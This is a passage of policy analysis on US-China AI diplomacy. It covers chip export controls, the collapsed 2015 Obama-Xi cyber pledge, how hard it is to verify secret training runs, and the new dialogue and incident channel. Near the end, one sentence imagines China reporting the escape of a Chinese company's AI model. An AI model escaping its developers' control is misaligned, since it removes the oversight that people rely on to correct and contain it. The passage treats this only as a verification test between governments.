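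Chinese sources give the most support to the suspicion about export controls. Chen listed easier access to technology and looser controls among the things that China truly cares about. Harding wants Trump to reject any deal that weakens controls on advanced chips or the machines that make them. Beijing has so far gained little relief by talking. The Commerce Department tightened the rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

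Harding also doubts that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify will constrain China much. Elly Rostoum points to a mid-2010s agreement against hacking, which she considers "pretty much gone now". In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. Private security firms recorded fewer Chinese break-ins over the following year, though the decline had begun before the promise. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. It had no inspectors, but the United States found out because companies could see some of the attacks on their own networks. A secret training run in a Chinese data centre would be harder for it to detect.

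Writing in the same collection as Rostoum, Kevin Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for further talks, because the two governments define risk differently and Beijing cares above all about protecting the party. Four days later the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel, so his forecast was about right.

Harding advises judging Beijing by what it carries out rather than what it announces. Successful test calls on the incident channel would prove little, since Chinese staff also answered test calls on the defence link. If Beijing reported the escape of a Chinese company's model before anyone in Washington had noticed it, that would be much better evidence. Chinese officials could reasonably ask the same of the United States.
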